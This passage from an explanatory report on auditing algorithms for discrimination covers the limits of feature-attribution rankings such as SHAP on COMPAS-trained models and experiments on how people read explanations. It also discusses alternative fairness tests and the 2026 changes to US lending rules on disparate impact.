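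Laberge and colleagues fitted these models to the COMPAS tool's general scores, using seven inputs, and examined two men whom ProPublica had contrasted. One, a Black man aged 22 with no priors and a misdemeanour charge, scored 6. The other, a white man aged 54 with three priors and a felony charge, scored 3. The best-fitting model predicted 4.9 and 2.5. They used Integrated Gradients, with the older man as the baseline, to divide the 2.4-point difference between these predictions among the inputs.

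In the best-fitting model, age and race both raised the younger man's score, while his lack of priors and lesser charge lowered it. An auditor with only this model might conclude that race helped to explain the difference, but race had a negative attribution in some of the models whose loss was within 2% of the minimum. In all of those models, age had a positive attribution and was the most important input. The partial order therefore puts age at the top and leaves race out.

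The tool may still use race or proxies for it even when race is left out of the ranking. A single conflicting model is enough to remove an input, so a looser error limit will remove more of them. Laberge and colleagues chose the 2% limit only to show that competing explanations exist. Their surrogates were rough, with a typical error of 2.11 points on the ten-point scale, and the researchers describe the analysis as a proof of concept rather than a finding about COMPAS. The result mainly weakens any confident claim that race explains the difference between these two men.

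Partial orders suit surrogate audits because nobody knows which good surrogate most resembles the hidden tool. They are less useful if the auditor can query the deployed model, because how other models differ doesn't affect what this one does.

### When everyone agrees on the ranking

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a different limit, which applies even if every auditor examines the same model and gets the same values. It concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness here means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline, not that every pair is ranked. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

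The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks. Under these assumptions, an auditor who uses only the attributions to infer how the model behaves near a case, such as whether raising an input would raise the prediction, may do no better than random guessing. Complete and linear attributions are therefore not guaranteed to answer such questions. Caraker and colleagues summarise the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both properties.

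A small model shows how this can happen with race. Half the defendants are Black, half are under 25, and the two are unrelated.

| | Under 25 | 25 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| White | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a young Black defendant, learning race first lowers the expected score from 0.45, the average for all defendants, to 0.40, the average for Black defendants. Learning race after age raises it from 0.55 to 0.60. These changes cancel out, so race has a SHAP value of zero and ranks last. Yet changing only this defendant's race would lower the score by 0.1.

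Despite the theorem, SHAP values can still be useful for some models. In a score that adds points, the sign of race's SHAP value shows which way race moved the prediction relative to the average. But the auditor has to know that the model works this way, which the attributions alone do not reveal. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For the young defendant, that means changing race from Black to white, keeping age the same, and comparing the two scores.

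## Do people who see the rankings recognise discrimination?

Even an accurate attribution is useful only if its readers draw the right conclusion from it. Researchers have tested this by showing people a model's predictions together with explanations. Their experiments measure up to three outcomes, which are whether people notice that a model uses a protected attribute, whether they judge the model unfair, and whether they make fairer decisions. People can do one of these without the others. For example, a loan officer might notice that a model uses sex and see nothing wrong with it, or might call the model unfair but still follow its advice.

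### Fairness judgements of a COMPAS-trained model

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed 160 US crowdworkers six defendants each from the COMPAS data. Participants guessed whether each defendant would reoffend, then saw a logistic regression's prediction with one of four kinds of explanation:

- Input influence: plus or minus signs for each input, showing the size and direction of its coefficient.
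- Demographic: the share of people in each category, such as an age group, whose outcome matched the prediction.
- Sensitivity: the changes to single inputs that would reverse the prediction.
- Case-based: the share of identical past defendants whose outcome matched the prediction.

Input influence is the closest of these to a ranking. The sensitivity explanation tests for direct reliance on race.

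Half the participants saw a model trained on the original data, with a coefficient of 0.177 for being Black. The others saw a model trained on data that the researchers had altered to reduce racial bias, which brought the coefficient to −0.036. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each prediction.

Participants rated the second model as fairer than the original (p = 0.03). They also gave lower fairness ratings for defendants whose prediction in the original model depended on their race (p < 0.001). Sensitivity explanations showed the difference between these defendants and the others more clearly than input-influence explanations did. The original model's confidence in these cases averaged only 52%, so even a small weight for race could change the prediction. A list of weights does not show which defendants are that close to the decision threshold. Such defendants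 made up a third of the cases each participant saw but only about 2% of the test data, so someone reading randomly chosen cases would rarely see one.

People who noticed race did not always judge the model unfair. About a third of participants considered the use of race fair or neutral, and they did not rate the original model less fair than the altered one. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because every participant passed a check that asked which of several inputs the software did not use.

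Participants who already trusted machine learning became more confident in the model's fairness when they saw input influence. One participant who saw the altered model approved of it because "it doesn't discriminate by race, but rather on age and prior convictions". People usually infer this when race ranks low, but prior convictions may be a proxy for race.

Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing an explanation is better than seeing none. It also did not test whether the explanations changed anyone's decisions.

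### When the explanation shows a proxy

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured both judgements and decisions. They added invented genders and colleges to real records from the lending site Prosper, so that 60% of men but 40% of women repaid on time. One model received the applicant's gender, and another received their college, with women's colleges serving as a proxy for gender.

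The researchers analysed responses from 350 US crowdworkers. Each participant saw ten applicants with the model's predictions and judged who would repay on time. The model approved three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction.

The researchers then told everyone that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, which violates the 80% rule. They also told some participants in the college version which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

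The table shows how each step changed participants' agreement, on a five-point scale, that the model was fair across genders. It also shows changes in the share of women they approved and in the ratio of that share to the share of men they approved. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Step | Fairness rating | Women approved | Ratio of women's to men's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
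| Gender version: add explanations | −0.89* | −13 points* | −0.13* |
| College version: add explanations | +0.11 | −7 points* | −0.10* |
| Gender version, with explanations: disclose the gap | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| College version, with explanations: disclose the gap | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
| College version, with explanations: disclose the gap and the colleges' link with gender | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |
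| College version, without explanations: disclose both | −0.42* | +8 points | +0.06 |

When the chart showed gender, participants judged the model much less fair, but they also approved fewer women. Some wrote that they had tried to ignore gender, and they tended not to reject the women they wrote this about. Across all participants, however, the explanations increased agreement with the model's biased predictions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise them.

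When the chart showed college, participants could see that the model used it, but their fairness ratings did not change significantly. Some took the negative bar for a women's college as information about the school's quality. One wrote, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

Telling participants about both the gap and the colleges' link with gender made them more critical of the model. When participants also had explanations, these disclosures made approval rates more equal, but much of this improvement only reversed the harm that the explanations had done. The approval ratio was 0.03 higher for participants who had explanations and both disclosures than for those who had no explanations or disclosures, and the difference was not significant. Practice may also explain some of the change, because every group learned about the gap before judging the second set of applicants.

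Equal approval rates are only one standard of fairness, and here they conflict with accuracy. Explanations raised participants' accuracy by about 4 percentage points in the gender version and 2 in the college version. The researchers had built a link between gender and repayment into the data, so participants who followed the model's bias were right slightly more often.

### Whether people correct the right predictions

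Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people identify a biased model's mistakes. They asked 600 crowdworkers to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw an AI recommendation, and two of the three groups also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that most influenced the recommendation.

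In one of these groups, the model used job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". In the other, it used words that predict gender, such as pronouns and "husband". Both models made the same 14 recommendations. They misclassified three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors, and got the other eight people right.

| Measure | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
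|---|---|---|---|
| Average fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap between women and men in the share of professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Above 19.3 points | 9.7 points |

The recommendations were identical, so the difference of about one point in the fairness ratings must come from the highlighted words. Participants judged fairness by the inputs they saw rather than by the group disparity, so they considered the model with job-related words fairer even though its errors followed gender stereotypes just as closely.

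*When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas article about the study, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted job-related words. The extra overrides did not improve accuracy, because participants also overrode more correct recommendations. The gap between women and men narrowed because participants mistook fewer women professors and more men professors for teachers.

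The selection of biographies makes this almost automatic. Suppose someone overrides a share r of the recommendations at random. The model wrongly calls three of the four women professors teachers, and it is right about all three men. This person would therefore mistake (3 − 2r)/4 of the women professors and r of the men professors for teachers. The gap is

(3 − 2r)/4 − r = 0.75 − 1.5r,

which is 30 points if the person overrides 30% of recommendations and 15 points if they override 40%. The real participants did better than chance, since they corrected more errors than they introduced. But the narrower gap does not show that gendered explanations helped them to recognise which recommendations were wrong. If a model's errors did not follow stereotypes, overriding its stereotypical recommendations could even create a gap.

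### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, the parole experiment with synthetic COMPAS profiles, reports a more favourable result. Its 48 lay participants made decisions unaided, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing how much each input contributed to the model's racial bias. The charts were simulated with random numbers. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias in a chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

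The researchers measured the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates. This gap shrank with each kind of help, but the number of decisions also doubled each time. The last column shows the average gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

| Condition | Decisions | Observed gap, in percentage points | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
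| No help | 8 | 26.6 | 27 |
| AI recommendations | 16 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Recommendations and fairness charts | 32 | 11.1 | 14 |

With only four candidates of each race, one lucky guess changes the accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points. Chance differences shrink as the number of decisions grows, so the smaller gap is not good evidence that the charts reduced bias. The researchers report that they simulated this problem in advance and found no significant effect, but the expected gaps suggest a large effect.

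*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) includes a small study of hate-speech detection. With some methods of highlighting important words, people's ratings of racial bias correlated well with a measure of the model's unfairness. One of these methods was occlusion, which removes a word and records how the prediction changes. References to race are often visible in the text, so the task is probably closer to Goyal's gender version than to the college version.

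Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers with a dashboard that showed four fairness measures for a system that recommends vacancies. The dashboard did not rank the system's inputs. After choosing an attribute such as age or gender, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, often naming the attribute instead of a group, and 14 were wrong.

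The employees did no better than the job seekers, and their years of experience made no difference. The strongest predictor of success was time spent on the task. After using the dashboard, participants had a median score of only 43% on a test of how well they understood the measures. Prior familiarity with fairness measures was strongly correlated with how well people thought they understood the dashboard (0.51), but only weakly with their test scores (0.20). Only ten participants used the page designed to show which other attributes might have contributed to a bias, although one of their tasks was to find such an attribute.

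### From lay participants to auditors

None of these experiments tested judges, loan officers or professional auditors, and such experiments seem to be rare or nonexistent. The closest group tested was human resources employees, but they used a dashboard of fairness measures rather than attributions.

Auditors have several advantages over the lay participants. Goyal's participants saw applicants one at a time, and nobody asked them to look for bias until they had judged the first ten. An auditor looks for discrimination from the start and, with the right data, can calculate approval rates and correlations rather than wait for someone to disclose them. Auditors also usually work to a legal or professional standard, so their personal views on using race should matter less than those of Dodge's participants did.

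Auditors are likely to have difficulty with proxies too, because the problem is missing information rather than a lack of skill. A bar labelled "college" does not show which colleges mainly admit women. An experienced auditor may think to check, but a proxy that combines several inputs is harder to anticipate. Technical experience does not guarantee a sound reading either. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, most of the researchers and practitioners had no principled way to choose between conflicting attributions.

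The results on decisions are more relevant to judges and loan officers, who use predictions case by case, as the participants did. They have more training than the participants and more information about each case, and their decisions have real consequences, so the effects could be larger or smaller for them. Still, Goyal's results are a reason not to give them attributions alone. An auditor who gives them an attribution chart should also include the approval rates for each group and explain which inputs are associated with the protected attribute.

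## Which other tests should an auditor run?

Participants in the lending experiment by Goyal and colleagues became more critical of the model once they knew how often it approved women and which colleges mainly admitted women. An attribution chart shows neither, so an auditor has to get this information from other tests. Each test below suits a particular kind of reliance, and several need less access to the model than SHAP does.

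### Changing only the protected attribute

The simplest test for direct reliance is to change each person's race in a set of real records, keep every other input the same, and count how many decisions change. The test requires black-box access to a model that takes race as an input, but no data on outcomes. If race occupies several one-hot columns, the auditor must change them together.

The auditor should count decision changes in each direction separately and record changes in the score. In the COMPAS-trained logistic regression that Dodge and colleagues showed to crowdworkers, being Black raised every defendant's predicted risk, but the decision depended on race for only about 2% of the test data. Even if race changes no decisions in a random sample of 1,000 records, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it would change fewer than about 0.3% of decisions in the population.

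An auditor who has records but cannot query the model needs an indirect test. Ferrara describes one for rankings, such as ordered lists of job applicants. The test removes whatever the recorded inputs can explain from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then checks whether the remainders are associated. An association could mean that the model uses race directly, but for a tool like COMPAS it could also come from questionnaire answers missing from the data.

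A prediction can pass the attribute-change test and still depend on questionable training data. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, trained a neural network on 3,702 COMPAS records. They filtered the test cases, and suggest that such a filter could keep only people whose prediction stays the same when their race changes. They then searched for a few training labels that, if reversed before retraining, would change a particular person's prediction. Reversing at most four labels changed the prediction for 27 of 200 people, compared with 10 when the labels were picked at random.

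This test requires the training data and the ability to retrain the model. It shows that some predictions depend on very few labels, but not that those labels are wrong. An auditor would need separate grounds to doubt them, such as evidence that police arrested Black people more readily for the same conduct.

### Quantitative input influence

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, generalise the attribute-change test. Instead of switching an input to one particular value, the auditor replaces it with a random value drawn from the population. The auditor also chooses a "quantity of interest", Q, such as one person's decision, the approval rate for women, or the gap between two groups. The influence of input i is

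ι(i) = Q(original inputs) − Q(inputs with i redrawn at random).

"Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence" gives the example of a moving company whose classifier hires 20% of female applicants. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. When an analyst redraws gender at random, the share of women hired stays the same. When the analyst redraws lifting ability instead, the share rises by 20%. The classifier therefore uses lifting ability rather than gender, and the company could legally defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

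The figures from this method, which replaces each defendant's race with a random draw, are not directly comparable with those from the attribute-change test, which switches everyone's race. If half of all defendants are Black, a random draw leaves a defendant's race unchanged half the time, so on average it changes half as many decisions as the switch does.

The choice of Q, the quantity of interest, can also hide direct reliance. For the classifier that flags young white and older Black defendants, redrawing race changes each defendant's decision half the time. But the classifier still flags 50% of each group, so race has no influence on either group's rate or on the gap between them. An auditor looking for direct reliance should therefore use individual decisions as Q.

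Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Datta, Sen and Zick describe a classifier that approves only older people with high incomes. For a young person with a low income, changing either input alone has no effect. In the Adult data, more than half of 19,537 people had a decision that no single input could influence. The researchers therefore also redraw sets of inputs together and average each input's added effect using the Shapley formula. When the quantity being measured is the model's output for one person, this average equals the marginal SHAP value.

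### Removing race's trace from the other inputs

Quantitative input influence can reveal proxies even when race is not an input. The auditor uses the gap between racial groups as the quantity of interest and redraws the inputs other than race one at a time. According to Datta, Sen and Zick, an input that strongly influences the gap is a proxy that helps cause it. But this test can miss a proxy whose effects on the groups' rates cancel out. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) describes a test that instead alters the other inputs until none of them reveals race. For a numerical input, such as the number of priors, the procedure has four steps.

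1. Find the distribution of the input within each racial group.
2. Construct a middle distribution by taking the median of the groups' values at each percentile.
3. Give each person the value at their own percentile in the middle distribution.
4. Run the original model on the altered records, without retraining it, and measure how much its accuracy falls.

If the median Black defendant has three priors and the median white defendant has one, both will have two after the change. People keep their rank within their group, so the input retains much of its other information. For categories, such as the type of charge, the procedure moves as few people as possible to give each group the same share in every category.

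Accuracy is a poor measure for a discrimination audit because a model can use a proxy without becoming more accurate. Adler and colleagues propose measuring consistency instead, which is the share of the model's original predictions that stay the same. This doesn't require outcome data, but the auditor still needs race labels and black-box access.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data in which one column held a row number, another held twice that number, and a third held its negative. A decision tree used only the first column, so a test of direct influence gave the other two no importance. When the researchers removed information about either of those two from the rest of the data, consistency fell to 53%, close to guessing, because the first column had carried the same information.

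For a decision tree trained on the Adult data, removing the trace of race left 92% of predictions unchanged, and removing the trace of sex left 87% unchanged. The researchers also studied 38,624 people released from prison in 15 US states in 1994. Prior arrests, age at release and time served had the most influence in three kinds of model that predicted rearrest.

The method can detect proxy reliance even without a group disparity. The bank described earlier makes offers to applicants with a high interest in borrowing if they live in mostly white zip codes, and to applicants with a low interest if they live in mostly Black ones. Suppose 90% of applicants of each race live in zip codes where their own race is the majority. Matching the groups' distributions moves 40% of each group to the other kind of zip code, and every move reverses the bank's decision, so consistency falls to 60% even though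 the bank makes offers to 50% of each race.

The procedure alters each input separately, so Adler and colleagues cannot guarantee that it removes every trace of race. Suppose each Black defendant gives matching answers to two yes-or-no questions, while each white defendant answers yes to one and no to the other. If half of each group answers yes to each question, the procedure leaves both columns unchanged, yet together they reveal race perfectly. The altered records may also contain combinations of values that no real person has, a weakness that marginal SHAP shares.

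### Predicting race from the inputs or the attributions

An auditor can look for such combinations by training a second classifier to predict race from all the model's inputs. This requires the data but not the model. On the Adult data, Adler and colleagues predicted sex from the other columns with a score of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and race with a score of about 0.25. The inputs contain far more information about sex than about race. The test can show that a model could use a proxy, but not whether it does.

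Mougan, Ferrara and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, define equal treatment as a model's attributions having the same distribution in every group. To test for this with their Equal Treatment Inspector, the auditor computes everyone's SHAP values and trains a second classifier, the inspector, to predict race from those values alone. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, describes how to measure the inspector's performance with the AUC. Here, the AUC is the chance that the inspector gives a random Black defendant a higher score than a random white defendant, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

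SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the overall average, so if they have the same distribution in both groups, the predictions do too. The reverse is not true. Suppose a score adds 0.2 for having no steady job and subtracts 0.2 for living with family. Each trait applies to 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants, and the two traits are independent within each group. Both groups then have the same distribution of scores. But 36% of Black defendants and 16% of white defendants have both traits, so the groups' attributions differ, and the best possible inspector can use them to tell the groups apart with an AUC of about 0.65.

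Ferrara interprets any result better than chance as proof that the model treats the groups differently. Such a result does show that the distribution of attributions differs between groups, but this can happen whenever a model uses an input that is more common in one group. The priors-only model, which flags 50% of Black defendants and 30% of white ones, has an AUC of 0.60, although it treats any two people with the same record alike. If race is itself an input with a fixed effect on the score, its SHAP value reveals each person's race and the AUC is 1, so an auditor looking for proxies should leave that value out.

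The inspector can also miss a proxy. If half of the bank's applicants live in mostly white zip codes, zip code and interest in a loan each have a SHAP value of +0.25 for everyone who gets an offer and −0.25 for everyone who doesn't. Half the applicants of each race get offers, so the attributions contain no information about race and the inspector's AUC is 0.5. Adler and colleagues' method suits this case better.

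### Comparing the groups, with or without many queries

To measure group disparity, the auditor directly compares positive prediction rates and error rates across groups. If the developer provides past predictions with race labels, plus outcomes for the error rates, the auditor doesn't need to query the model.

Ferrara warns against comparing a measured gap with a fixed threshold such as the 80% rule. The gap may cross the threshold by chance in a small group, such as young Black women, and a real gap may stay within it in a large group. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that take group size into account, with Bayesian estimates for small groups, though some groups are too small for any conclusion.

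Queries become a constraint when an outsider has to pay for them or the developer limits them. If the model flags about half of each group, the number of people the auditor must sample from each group is roughly

n = 1.92 / ε²,

where ε is the margin of error at 95% confidence. A margin of 3 percentage points takes about 2,100 people per group, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to reduce this number by choosing the queries carefully. With two groups, each query consists of one person from each, and the auditor learns only the difference between the model's two predictions. The auditor starts with a set of candidate patterns for these differences, queries pairs for which the candidates give different values, and discards the candidates that don't match the result. When the remaining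 candidates give the same values for nearly all pairs, the auditor can calculate the gap without querying everyone.

They tested this method on models trained on COMPAS and two other datasets. After 1,000 queries, its error was generally much smaller than the error from random sampling or from reconstructing the whole model, though reconstruction was almost exact when it identified the right model. For a linear model trained on COMPAS, the error in the estimated gap was about 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for an earlier method that also chose its queries.

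Such precision can apply only to the records the auditor holds. Even if the auditor measures the gap among the 5,278 Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data perfectly, it has a standard error of up to 1.4 percentage points as an estimate of the gap in a larger population. The savings also depend on at least one candidate pattern being close to the true one, which an outsider may be unable to check.

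The method also shows where the gap is larger. On COMPAS data, Ajarra and Basu found larger estimated disparities among non-white defendants with several prior arrests. They caution that these patterns do not measure feature importance or show what causes the gap.

### Dividing a gap among the inputs

Comparing rates does not show which inputs produce the gap. According to *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Scott Lundberg, a developer of SHAP, used Shapley values in 2020 to test for demographic parity. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) defines fairness Shapley values that add up to the demographic parity difference. To compute them, an auditor multiplies the model's output by 1/p for people in one group and by −1/p for people in the other, where p is the share of the population in that person's group, then computes Shapley values for the result and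 averages them over everyone.

With marginal SHAP, this gives each input's average SHAP value in one group minus its average in the other, the same result as the earlier formula for tracing a gap in average scores. The new definition also covers error rates. If the auditor averages only over people who were not rearrested and explains the flag instead of the score, these differences add up to the gap in false positive rates. The method requires black-box access and race labels, and the error-rate version also requires outcomes.

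Begley and colleagues trained a neural network on the Adult data, then retrained it until changing a person's sex no longer affected its output. The fairness Shapley value for sex fell to zero, but those for marital status and relationship rose. The demographic parity difference fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the two networks agreed on more than 98% of predictions. An auditor who only changed each person's sex and compared the outputs would have judged the retraining a complete success, but the fairness values still summed to nearly all of the original gap.

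They also corrected the original network to bring the gap close to zero. In the corrected version, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the contributions of marital status and the other inputs, so the network achieved near-equal rates by relying directly on sex.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects in COMPAS

Fairness Shapley values show which inputs account for a gap between groups, but not why the groups differ on those inputs. If priors account for most of a gap, the cause might be policing, poverty, or one group's lower average age. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) uses a causal model to separate some of these explanations.

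Their model divides the variables in the COMPAS data into three kinds. Race is the protected attribute. Age and sex may be associated with race, but race does not cause them. Juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge may be consequences of race, for instance through biased policing. The model then splits the gap between non-white and white defendants by imagining changes to the white defendants, one step at a time:

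- Direct effect: change their race, but keep the criminal record they would have had as white people.
- Indirect effect: now give them the record they would have had if they were not white.
- Spurious effect: the difference that remains between them and the actual non-white defendants, which the model attributes to age and sex.

The table applies this to the COMPAS tool's own predictions and to actual rearrests. The parts are in percentage points and are signed so that they add up to the gap. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

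| Part of the gap | COMPAS tool's predictions | Rearrest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.1 ± 2.6 |
| Indirect | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 1.2 |
| Spurious | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 3.2 ± 1.5 |
| Total | 17.5 | 8.2 |

Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that accepts differences due to age and sex but not those due to race or criminal record. They require every unacceptable effect on the predictions to be zero and every acceptable one to match the corresponding effect on rearrest. COMPAS fails this test on the direct and indirect effects, and the researchers conclude that the predictions violate the legal doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact.

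The direct effect doesn't support the first of these conclusions. The researchers list race among the algorithm's inputs, but Northpointe's documentation does not. In the researchers' analysis, the "direct" effect includes any effect of race on the prediction that does not pass through a recorded variable, so the 6 points may come from questionnaire answers missing from ProPublica's files.

The split also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both race and the outcome, or both criminal record and the outcome. This is hard to defend for criminal records, since family income or local policing could affect both the record and later arrests. Using rearrest as the standard for acceptable effects also builds any bias in arrests into the test.

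An auditor can measure the direct effect of race on a COMPAS-trained model's output by changing the race input and rerunning the model. The auditor needs causal assumptions only to divide the rest of the racial disparity in outputs into indirect and spurious effects.

### Testing one COMPAS-trained model

Suppose a researcher trains a model on COMPAS data and obtains the earlier risk score:

score = 0.2 + 0.3 × (three or more priors) + 0.2 × (under 25) + 0.1 × (Black).

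The court flags scores above 0.45, so it flags everyone with three or more priors and all Black defendants under 25. For simplicity, this example assumes equal numbers of Black and white defendants. Half of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have three or more priors. In each group, 20% are under 25, regardless of how many priors they have. Police rearrest 60% of people with three or more priors and 40% of the rest.

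As before, a SHAP ranking of the score's inputs puts race last. The table shows what an auditor would find with the other tests, starting with the one that needs the least access.

| Test | Result | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Compare flag rates | 60% of Black and 30% of white defendants | There is a large group disparity, of unknown cause |
| Compare false positive rates | 52% and 22% | The disparity also affects people who are not rearrested |
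| Change only race | 12% of decisions change | The model relies directly on race |
| Remove race's trace from priors and age, but keep the race column | 9% of decisions change | The model also relies on information about race in other inputs |
| Run the inspector on the SHAP values for priors and age | AUC of 0.60 | The attributions for these inputs differ by race |
| Divide the gap in flag rates with fairness Shapley values | Priors 18 points, race 12, age 0 | Priors contribute most, but race contributes a large share |
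| Split the gap causally | Direct 14 points, indirect 16, spurious 0 | Race affects the flags through criminal records, if it causes the difference in records |

The third test alone establishes direct reliance, whatever the ranking. It also identifies the people affected, who are all under 25 with fewer than three priors. The next two tests show that deleting the race column would still leave some information about race. Priors are the only remaining source of that information here, so the auditor can ask whether the court has a good reason to use them.

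The last two rows attribute different shares of the gap to race because they compare different people. The Shapley method averages over both groups, while the causal method starts with white defendants, 14% of whom the model would flag if only their race changed. If the developers removed the points for being Black, the model would flag only people with three or more priors, and the gap would fall from 30 points to 20. Neither figure predicts this change exactly.

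The causal row is the least certain. If race and criminal record are associated only because of a common cause, the 16 points are spurious rather than indirect. The model and its predictions would be the same in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by querying the model further.

### When the classifier is a language model

A language model that reads a case file has no fixed list of inputs to rank. The file may state the defendant's race directly or suggest it through a name, neighbourhood or school. An attribution method can score each word, but the relevant words vary from file to file, and the effect of race may be spread over many of them.

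Even with only black-box access, auditors can make pairs of files that are identical except for the cue they want to test, and compare the model's decisions. Changing the stated race tests whether the model relies on race directly, while changing a name from one more common among white people to one more common among Black people tests whether it relies on a proxy for race. The auditor must change every mention consistently, including relatives' surnames, and use many names for each group, because a single name may also suggest age or social class.

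Language models can give different answers to the same file, so the auditor also has to measure how often decisions change between runs on identical files. Suppose the auditor changes the names in 1,000 files from typically white to typically Black, and 60 decisions change from low to high risk while 40 change from high to low. If 8% of decisions also change when the auditor reruns the files unaltered, most of these 100 changes are probably random. The net increase of 20 high-risk decisions is better evidence of bias, but chance alone would produce a net change at least this large, in either direction, about 5% of the time.

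If swapping the defendant's name doesn't change the model's output, the auditor has ruled out only the name as an influence. The model could still respond to the defendant's address, school or way of speaking in a police interview, and the auditor would have to vary each of these separately. Some cues are hard to change without also changing facts relevant to the case. The auditor should therefore compare the model's decisions and errors across groups on real, unaltered files, where all the cues appear together.

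## What do the law and regulators ask for, and can a ranking supply it?

Feature attributions can help answer the legal questions of whether a credit model uses a protected attribute directly and why it refused a particular applicant. They help little with a disparate-impact claim, which concerns outcomes for whole groups. Courts that use the COMPAS tool and lenders in the European Union face different rules.

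### Direct use of protected attributes in US lending

According to the property news outlet RISMedia (2026), the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, national origin, age, religion and other protected characteristics. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, which cover every aspect of a credit transaction, from the application to debt collection (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*).

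The ban applies to any difference in treatment, however small. If a lender's score adds one point out of 800 for being male, sex will probably rank last, but the lender still treats men and women differently. Changing only an applicant's sex and comparing the two scores would reveal this, wherever sex ranks.

Age is a partial exception. Regulation B allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age if age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. Whether an attribution for age is a problem therefore depends on whether it raises or lowers older applicants' scores, and a ranking by absolute size doesn't show this.

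A credit model's ranking often has no row for race, because Regulation B restricts lenders from asking about it for most loans other than mortgages. The model can still use proxies for race. A lender that picks a proxy to exclude a group discriminates intentionally, but the proxy's attribution is not evidence of the lender's motive.

### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

For decades, Regulation B included an "effects test", which allowed disparate-impact claims against lenders. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact liability. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the effects test and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such claims. The change took effect on July 21, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

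Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's summary, notes that the bureau had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since the act took effect. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

The legal dispute is over whether Congress meant the act to allow claims based on effects. The act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a protected attribute, and the CFPB argues that these words do not refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG (2026). Opponents disagree, and the older version of Regulation B supported them, citing the act's legislative history as evidence that Congress intended an effects test.

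The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington, DC, in May 2026. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports the Massachusetts suit for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the Washington plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The revised regulation therefore applies in December 2026. The blog predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court, and says the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB because the act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

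Lenders can still face such claims under other laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and some states have their own rules.

Where the law allows a disparate-impact claim, a ranking supplies little of the evidence for it. Suppose a lender gives overdrafts only to people above a certain income, and 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants earn enough. The ratio of approval rates is 0.75, below the four-fifths benchmark. The ranking gives all the attribution to income and none to sex. It would be the same if 60% of each group earned enough.

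An investigator needs the approval rates, evidence on whether the income requirement predicts repayment, and a comparison with other rules that might work equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates. Fairness Shapley values could identify income as the source of the gap, but they could not show whether the lender has a good reason to use it.

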